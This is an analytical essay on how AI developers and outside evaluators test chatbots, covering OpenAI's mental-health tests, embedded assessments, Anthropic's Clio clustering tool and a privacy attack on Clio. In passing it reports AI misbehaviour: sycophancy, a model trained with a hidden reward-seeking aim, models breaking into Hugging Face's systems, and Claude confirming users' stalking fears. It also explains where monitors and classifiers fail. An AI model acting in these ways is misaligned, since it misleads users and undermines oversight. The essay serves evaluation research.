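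In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received many strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

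The *New York Times* eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and few can have involved HH, which was available for only a few days. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide in April, filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. The suit may have sped up the company's work on tests for emotional dependency and distress, which it had already announced earlier that month.

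Most of the legal pressure came after the new tests. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent.

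### How common the newly listed problems were

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change a lot as its methods improved. They count signs in conversations, not diagnoses or harm that ChatGPT caused. Outsiders have little to compare them with. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that the public knows little about how chatbots behave at this scale beyond a few company reports.

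Random audits work poorly for signs as rare as those of psychosis or mania, which is an argument for putting such signs on a list of things to watch for. Only about 0.01% of messages suggested either condition, so a random sample of 3,000 messages would have only a 26% chance of including one.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows what the older tests had missed. When OpenAI ran its new tests on the version of GPT-5 it had released in August, only 27% of answers were acceptable on the mental health test and 51% on the emotional reliance test. The same model scored between 80% and 88% on the two existing self-harm tests. The October version scored 93% and 98% on the new tests. OpenAI had built the new tests from cases that its models handled badly, which explains some of the low scores, but the August model also seems to have been much better at what OpenAI was already measuring.

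OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released it anyway and promised to investigate further. The decision was defensible, because the model still did better than the August version and the evidence from A/B tests was too limited to be conclusive. But the addendum doesn't specify a score that would have stopped the launch, so outsiders can't tell how firm OpenAI's promise to block launches is.

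OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to make its models too reserved. A measure of popularity had favoured HH, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The warning linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Better tests of single conversations also miss danger that builds up over several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short, temporary notes that carry warning signs into later chats. So far the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance on a chatbot, even though it is likely to grow over many conversations.

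### The edges of a newer list

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to track such gradual harm by looking only at what the AI writes. They built detectors for eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm. Four are claims by the model to have consciousness, human experience, a physical body or emotions. The other four are encouraging attachment to itself, presenting itself as a replacement for human relationships, promising unconditional agreement, and helping a user violate someone's privacy.

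The team chose narrowly defined behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm and that a detector could identify from a single answer. Its list, which it called "intentionally non-exhaustive", does not include ordinary flattery. The closest item, a promise of unconditional agreement, requires the model to commit to backing the user whatever the evidence, so a detector would probably not flag praise for a soggy cereal cafe.

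The best detector uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious answers, and a language model then judges only those. On answers labelled by a person, it found 76% of the listed behaviours on average, and 86% of its flags were correct. On a large public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifier cut the language model's work by 97%. The researchers also examined 705 conversations from people who had experienced delusions or similar trouble with chatbots. Once a behaviour had appeared, it was roughly four to seven times as likely as usual to appear in the next answer, which suggests that runs of flags could reveal more than any single flag.

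The list of behaviours was one limit. Another was that Akpinar and colleagues had left role-play out of their training data. In conversations from Replika, where role-play is common, the language model used alone flagged 27% of answers as claiming a physical body. The trained classifiers flagged far fewer. Most of the language model's flags involved stage directions, such as a described hug, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was catching real claims or misreading fiction. They also couldn't estimate how many cases the detectors missed in real conversations, because they had checked only flagged answers by hand. Auditing a random sample could provide that estimate, but the researchers advise against people routinely reading users' conversations, to protect privacy.

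## What evaluators choose to test: three studies of coverage

OpenAI's missing test for flattery was a gap at one company, but three studies from 2025 and 2026 cover the whole industry. Two count what developers and outsiders test, and the third examines the terms on which outsiders are allowed to test.

### How an evaluation gets its scope

A developer chooses what to cover in the release report that accompanies its new model. Academics also choose freely what to test, but most have access only to the public product. Outsiders who want more access have to negotiate with the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the developer usually grants this access through an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

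An evaluator's access to a model limits what it can test. If a public model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns that the safeguard works but not what the model could explain without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. In exchange, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test.

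Evaluators also tend to use existing tests, because designing a new one is slow. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents of five large developers and found MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, in those of all five.

Buyers and regulators also influence what developers test. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), one developer says that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Consistent with this, manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's documents after the EU code named it.

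### What release reports leave out

Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each on seven kinds of social impact, giving 0 if it didn't mention the impact, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if a reader could properly understand what the developer had done. For the two cost categories, they also gave credit for details of hardware and resource use.

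| Subject | Release reports that were silent | Outside entries in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

The last row covers the pay and working conditions of people who label training data and screen disturbing material. An outside source that tests several models adds several entries to the right-hand column.

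Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. A release report scores 0 on every subject it omits, whereas the team found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so those rarely score 0. Excluding omitted subjects raises the release reports' average to about 1.7, based on the study's tables, and cuts the outside studies' lead by about half.

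More worryingly, the table shows that nearly all the developers disclosed nothing about what they pay their moderators, and outsiders had nothing on it either. Outsiders can't find this out unless the company tells them, whereas anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot produces hate speech, and many have. Outside attention also goes mostly to models from the best-known American and Chinese developers, and some smaller developers had a single entry.

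The team interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers about why companies test for some things and not others. They said companies test for sensitive content because it is fairly easy to define and because an offensive answer embarrasses the company. One interviewee said that bias, in the current political climate, is "something we downplay". Another said that companies don't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". For privacy and labour, part of the problem is that good testing methods don't exist.

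Developers once knew how to report environmental costs and mostly stopped, so a lack of methods can't explain why they now report so little. The four models in the study from the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting these costs, and the eleven from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Reporting on bias also declined over several years, although it increased again in the last quarter studied. Ten interviews are too few to establish why reporting declined, but they make it seem unlikely that developers simply forgot.

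Developers may have run tests that they didn't report. The study also did not assess the quality of the tests it counted. It excluded reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had written in cooperation with developers. Those reports deal with subjects such as biosecurity, which are not among the seven. Excluding them was sensible for a study of social impacts, but it means that the percentages describe only part of what evaluators test.

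### How 88% coverage can mean very little

Prandi and colleagues started instead with the severe risks, asking how much of the best-known public test material relates to the four systemic risks in the EU code: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

The researchers took six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, with 194,955 questions in total. Experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand, marking which of 22 capabilities and tendencies from the code each question tested. Three AI models then labelled the same sample, and the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled all the questions. The code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so the researchers matched them themselves and added up the labels for each risk.

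| Systemic risk | Coverage | Main contributions to the count | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640), bias (56,249) | 642 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 1.7% | Harmful use of capabilities (1,857), lawlessness (1,353) | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent (813) | 0 |

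For loss of control, the zero covers evading human oversight, self-replication and doing AI research.

Most of the 88.2% figure for manipulation comes from exam questions, so it overstates how thoroughly manipulation is tested. If a model gets a factual question in MMLU wrong, it has stated a falsehood, so the question counts as a test of hallucination. Because hallucination can contribute to manipulation, the question also counts as a test of manipulation. A question about the boiling point of ethanol is therefore treated as evidence about whether a model can talk someone out of voting. A question with two of the relevant labels also counts twice.

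Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. That would put coverage of manipulation below coverage of loss of control. But the loss-of-control figure is also inflated, because most of the 813 questions on misalignment are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they counted questions with only an indirect connection to a risk, and that real coverage is probably lower than their figures. They still conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. That may be right, but neither is the same as manipulation, and a regulator who saw only the headline figure might stop watching for manipulation because it was the one risk that seemed well covered.

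The very low figures for the other three risks are more reliable as a description of these six benchmarks, since ordinary labelling errors could hardly hide a large number of questions on self-replication. They are weaker evidence about testing in general, because the six do not include SecureBio, a biology benchmark that the team's own survey lists among the tests OpenAI and Anthropic use. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that confidential tests by outside specialists are also missing. The figures do show that a developer could not demonstrate compliance with the EU code using popular public benchmarks alone.

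### What testers with inside access look at

The confidential tests cover much of what those benchmarks omit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) as areas for independent evaluation. For GPT-5, outsiders tested long-range autonomy, scheming, deception, the planning of laboratory work and hacking. OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let others read the chain of thought. On mental health, it consults doctors and a council on well-being, but as advisers rather than independent testers.

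METR was unusually clear about the limits of its work on GPT-5, stating that it had not assessed misuse, weapons of mass destruction, persuasive ability or the effects of widespread use in society. Readers of that list know not to treat a good result as an assessment of the whole model.

Government testers concentrate on similar risks. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These remits leave some room for other work, and the British institute helped run the 2026 study in which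 AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

There is a good case for keeping a public evaluator's remit narrow. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons that universities lack, and few people can do this kind of testing, so it makes sense to use them where a mistake could kill thousands. University researchers can already study bias through the public product, and Reuel and colleagues show that they do so in detail. A state body that graded chatbots on bias or political speech would also face accusations of censorship, perhaps fairly, and could lose the cooperation that its security work depends on. Brundage and colleagues report that, through this work, the British and American institutes found safety problems before release and developers then fixed them.

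This arrangement fails for harms that are unrelated to national security but can't be studied from outside. Examples include energy use, moderators' working conditions, and the effect of an update on millions of users, which only the developer can see in its A/B tests. Academics lack the data, and testers with inside access are looking for other harms. A government could help without widening its testing remit by requiring developers to publish the data, as Reuel and colleagues recommend.

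Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with deep access to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. Auditors would choose their own measures and could change the scope as problems emerged. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they would benefit from the demand, but the proposal would still fill a gap because testers with inside access have mostly not examined social effects.

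### How OpenAI agreed the scope of its embedded assessments

An embedded assessment places outside evaluators within an AI developer, where they can examine its internal systems and records. The idea gained support after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access". That month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommended that developers start with at least three subjects: the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend.

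*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also named four priority areas of its own, the first of which is its "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and each claim should include the risks it covers and its limits.

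On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations differ in what they assess and how much choice they have, according to their own announcements and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Agreed subject | Freedom to choose what to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four claims, set in advance |
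| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | May request more access; OpenAI decides |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December and covers a handful of models. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, takes no payment for it. OpenAI can request redactions and bars Transluce from publishing results on models that remain internal, but Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That record should be valuable whatever the pilot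 finds, because it will show outsiders the limits of the test and who set them.

Critics think OpenAI gave the assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with staff the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

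OpenAI has legitimate reasons to restrict access to its Slack, which must contain many trade secrets and personal matters. But an assessor without access could miss a lot, as the Slack channel about GPT-4o's flattery shows. An outsider limited to test results and approved employees might well have agreed that the update was ready.

The choice of subject limits these assessments in a different way. All four concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, chiefly during training and internal use. Developers and assessors have good reason to begin there, because earlier outside tests mostly reached models through external interfaces shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building such work around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. This gives assessors specific claims to test, and if a claim's limits are stated, a careful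 reader can also see what it leaves out. But if a developer makes no claim about, say, emotional dependence on its chatbot, assessors have no claim to test on that subject.

### Searching without a named harm

Each of OpenAI's outside evaluations starts from a particular capability, such as hacking, though OpenAI has called them "open-ended testing" because the testers choose their own methods. METR's embedded assessment is closer to an open-ended search, because OpenAI has asked METR to look for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can change its searches and experiments as it learns more, but only within one training run. METR had not published results by early December 2026.

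An earlier experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how well such a search can work. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the secret aim of getting high scores from the automated system used in its training, even where that system rewarded odd things such as chocolate in every recipe. They then asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to look for worrying behaviour in the model and find its causes. Three teams found the aim, all of which could examine the model's internals and its training data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as most outside testers do.

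Probably no checklist would have included this aim, so the result is encouraging, but it rests on only four attempts. Three succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the teams had reason to suspect that there was something to find. METR's staff have no such assurance, and if they find nothing, outsiders will not know whether the training run was clean or the search was weak. OpenAI could help settle that by planting a few faults in the material beforehand and counting how many METR finds.

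## Anthropic's Clio: searching conversations without a list

METR's search covers a single training run at OpenAI. Since 2024, Anthropic has run a similarly open search of its users' conversations with a tool called Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Clio groups a large sample of conversations by similarity, and an analyst looks through the groups for anything that seems wrong, without having to name a harm first and count how often it occurs. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Clio* that the tool could reveal "unknown unknowns", meaning risks and uses that the company had not anticipated.

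### From a conversation to a map

Suppose a tenant asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how long she has to contest an eviction. Her conversation goes through five steps.

1. A small, cheap version of Claude reads the conversation and answers a question that the analyst has chosen, such as what the user wanted. The answer is at most two sentences long and should leave out names and other identifying details. Hers might be "The user asked how to respond to an eviction notice."
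2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. A larger version of Claude reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a short description that set the group apart, such as "Advise tenants on disputes with landlords".
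4. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of groups.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map or a tree. They can colour the map by language, by growth or by how often Anthropic's screening classifiers flagged each group.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that, at 2024 prices, running Clio on 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) each would cost $48.81, nearly all of it for the summaries. Anthropic keeps the value of *k* secret because a spammer who knew it could work out how small a network must be to avoid forming a group of its own.

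### How accurately Clio sorts

To test Clio, the researchers chose 20 everyday topics and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without a list of the topics. It then received the list and matched each group to the closest topic. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between the topics.

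These are good results for sorting, but the researchers had named every topic beforehand, so the 94% doesn't measure how well Clio reveals something new. They also had Clio generate its own headings and judged most of them sensible, although it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that covered both complex topics and technology problems. A harder test would be to hide a few dozen conversations involving an unfamiliar harm among a million ordinary ones and see whether analysts noticed them.

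The researchers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where Claude left out some of the requests, though it tended to keep the more harmful ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations cover more than one topic. Clio puts each of these conversations in only one group.

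### Three networks of accounts

Clio's clearest success was finding a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam. In each conversation, an account asked for keywords that would help a web page rank higher in search results. A shop owner might reasonably ask for the same thing, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but it was suspicious that many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. A classifier that scores one conversation at a time would have correctly passed them all, so improving it would not have helped. Clio put the conversations in one large group, and Anthropic's staff then investigated and removed the accounts.

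In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for a single violation. It closed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also led investigators to several high-traffic accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

Simpler software that looks for repeated text would have missed several of these attempts, because the wording varied while the meaning stayed the same. However, all three were large operations, which form the most conspicuous groups. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, so it is hard to judge how much work each discovery took.

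### A second opinion on the classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its screening classifiers. Claude read a random sample of 500,000 conversations and gave each a "concern score" from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (needs immediate review). For each group, the researchers compared the average score with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The groups where the measures disagreed were the most useful, because a high score with few flags suggests that the classifiers missed harmful conversations, while a low score with many flags suggests false alarms.

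| Group of conversations | What the classifiers did | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often failed to flag them | False negatives |
| Role-play without limits on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% | False negatives |
| An "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% | False negatives |
| CVs and job applications | Often flagged them, perhaps because they contain so much personal information | False alarms |
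| Programming questions related to security | Flagged several harmless groups | False alarms |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged them | False alarms |

This is an easy way to find mistakes that affect a whole type of conversation, and it gives engineers something specific to fix. But the concern score is a model's judgement, and the researchers treated it as the truth. They had checked the scores against people's ratings of 200 conversations, and the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.84. Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged half of those conversations, so the check provides little evidence of how well Claude recognises harm that those tools miss.

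The scoring instructions also pointed Claude towards familiar dangers by giving self-harm, threats of violence and illegal activity as examples of serious concern. A polite conversation in which Claude gives a tenant the wrong deadline would probably score 1. Comparing the scores with the flags can therefore reveal false negatives but is much less likely to reveal an unlisted harm.

### What cheap reading changes

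To have a good chance of seeing a harm that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would need to read 300,000 random conversations, which would take them 10,000 hours. At Clio's 2024 price, a model can read that many for about $146.

People still have to check what the model flags. The 300,000 conversations would contain about three real cases. If the model found all three and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, reviewers would also receive about 300 false alarms. Checking these would take roughly ten hours, a thousandth of the original time, although about 300 people would have a harmless conversation read by a stranger. Covering all 10 million conversations in the earlier example would cost less than $5,000 and take about 340 hours of review, which a large developer could easily manage.

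The assumed false alarm rate of 0.1% is plausible for a narrow question, such as whether the user asked how to make a nerve agent, but finding unlisted harms requires a much broader one, such as whether the conversation could have hurt anyone. Anthropic warns researchers that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Giving Claude the option to answer "nothing notable" helps, but it still tends to name an issue when asked about harm. At a 5% false alarm rate, the three real cases would be among 15,000 harmless ones, and reviewing them all would take 500 hours.

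Grouping reduces this work because an analyst can dismiss a hundred similar false alarms after reading one title. But it can also hide a rare case among similar conversations.

### How unknown the unknowns are

Analysts using Clio still make choices that limit what they can find. They decide which conversations to include, what information Claude should extract from each one and which of the resulting groups to examine more closely. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related, even loosely, to US politics or voting. It then ran Clio on those conversations and had staff look through the groups for new kinds of harm. Most of the activity it removed as a result was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned.

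Anthropic ran a similar search in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company used the results to improve its safeguards and act against some accounts. In both cases it chose a subject in advance but not a particular harm, so the searches were more open than a classifier's but less open than the phrase "unknown unknowns" suggests.

The choice of question probably matters most. If analysts asked what each user wanted, the tenants would be grouped as people seeking legal advice, and the group's title would not show that the deadlines were wrong. An analyst could find the problem by asking a different question, such as whether Claude had given a specific legal deadline, but someone would have to think of that question first.

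Clio should do better with the phone scam in Tagalog from the earlier example. Claude writes every summary in English, so the script could be grouped with English scripts for the same fraud. Accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested, though Tagalog was not one of them. Clio would be less help with the man who asks about a woman's gym timetable, her car and tracking tags in separate chats. It groups conversations by topic rather than by user, so it would probably put his three chats in three harmless groups.

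A single extreme case is the hardest for Clio to find. Clio assigns every conversation to a group, even when the fit is poor, and Claude bases the group's title on 50 summaries from it. In a group of 1,000, any one conversation has a 5% chance of being included, and even then it is only one of the 50. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a lone example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a harm is absent. A purpose-built classifier is still better for the rare and severe risks at the top of most watchlists.

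### Later studies with a harm in mind

Two of Anthropic's larger studies since then began with a particular concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that Claude was "disempowering" people, meaning leading them to false beliefs, moral judgements that were not really their own, or actions that conflicted with their values. One model screened 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 and discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated the rest for each kind of risk, from none to severe.

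The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. A person reading 3,000 random conversations would expect to find only two, too few to learn much about the problem. The full sample contained more than a thousand.

After rating the conversations, the researchers grouped the worrying ones by what happened in them. In some, Claude told users that their suspicions of being stalked or watched were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages for people over dozens of exchanges, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to copy the messages word for word. These patterns would be hard to list in advance. Users also gave above-average ratings to the conversations with more potential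 for disempowerment, which fits what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval.

The study's screening model missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. For privacy reasons, the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether a person became more dependent on Claude over several months. They mainly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards.

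Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for sycophancy. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the researchers kept about 639,000 from different users and found roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because people asked about them often enough to make them the largest source of sycophantic answers.

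The researchers found that Claude gave in more often when people argued with it, and they used this finding to write training examples for its next models. They then had the new models continue real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. The models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new examples.

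The researchers also found something they had not set out to measure. People were asking Claude about immigration, medicine doses and debt, and some said they couldn't afford a professional. Because of this finding, Anthropic now plans tests for high-stakes advice on law, health, parenting and money. A test of legal advice might catch the tenants' wrong deadline.

In both studies, the percentages came from fixed categories, and reading or grouping the conversations revealed details the categories missed. Anthropic now recommends that other researchers combine the methods in this way. It warns that Clio's groups can't reliably measure how common a harm is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different groups. The instructions for titling groups also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a title may sound worse than most of the conversations in its group. Open-ended search is therefore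 better for deciding what to add to a list than for replacing the list.

### The privacy objection

When Clio reads a million private conversations for research, four safeguards help avoid exposing the people in them. Claude leaves private details out of the summaries and again out of the group descriptions, Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations, and a model removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or small group, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

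Anthropic relaxes these rules when it uses Clio to investigate abuse. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised employees trace a group back to individual accounts and read conversations flagged as breaking its usage rules. Without these exceptions, Anthropic could see that a spam network existed but not close its accounts. Users have to trust the company's internal controls to prevent staff from misusing this access. They have some protection because Anthropic doesn't close accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

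In March 2026, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper by outside researchers, showed that Clio's protections for research could fail under a deliberate attack. The researchers built their own copy of Clio and gave it invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. The attacker knew a few facts about a target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make Clio's description of a group of conversations reveal the target's illness. When the copy ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the illness of 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. Across four families of models, the built-in privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed an illness.

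Those results came from samples of about 1,000 conversations, and the attack became much less effective in larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on only 2% of the targets when the copy used Claude. It was always right about those targets, however, and a 2% chance of exposing someone's medical history is still serious.

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing the current version of their paper. The company acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was and described some defences it was exploring. In August 2026, it published its own assessment, concluding that planting conversations was possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker would have to act before knowing a study's dates or questions, and enough of the planted conversations would have to get through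 random sampling and human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify people from the results of three studies and failed.

Annamalai and colleagues are not satisfied, because outside researchers who help design a study, or people they know, might know its details in advance. The Imperial College team also worked from finished results, so its audit did not test an attack that begins with planted conversations. Anthropic is probably right that the danger is small now, because the target's conversation must also be in the random sample, which no attacker can control. The danger will grow if Anthropic lets many more people help design studies. It matters less for abuse investigations, because Anthropic doesn't publish their results.

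Differential privacy would offer firmer protection. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can change the published results. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes one such system, Urania. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania running on Claude models, their confident guesses were right only about half the time, even when the guarantee was weak. But differential privacy makes the results less detailed, and it is poorly suited to abuse investigations, where one dangerous conversation should visibly change the results.

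### Who else searches this way

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, METR and teams at Stanford and Oxford, use Clio to answer their own questions. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves, and could publish findings that embarrassed the company. The groups studied how people work with AI, how people feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. None was looking for new harms, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) admits that its own staff would not have thought of some of the research. Outsiders can therefore help find what a company has overlooked.

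The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can produce misleading results. The groups tested their questions on public conversations, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had distorted them. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations behind a result. Anthropic removed or edited less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly to hide how people had got around its safeguards. It passes any signs of misuse to its safety staff.

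Other large developers have built similar tools, but their published studies deal mostly with how people use AI. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) grouped nearly 15 million interactions and matched them to official lists of occupations, work tasks and household activities. Google's filters removed health information before the analysis, and the researchers discarded any group with fewer than ten users. Those choices are sensible for an economic study, but they would make it hard to notice a new kind of harm to a few people.

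According to Annamalai and colleagues, Microsoft has used a system much like Clio to study health conversations, while OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT use relied on classifiers with fixed labels, as many as 333 in one classifier. Fixed labels are less likely to expose private details, but they can't reveal a use that nobody has labelled.

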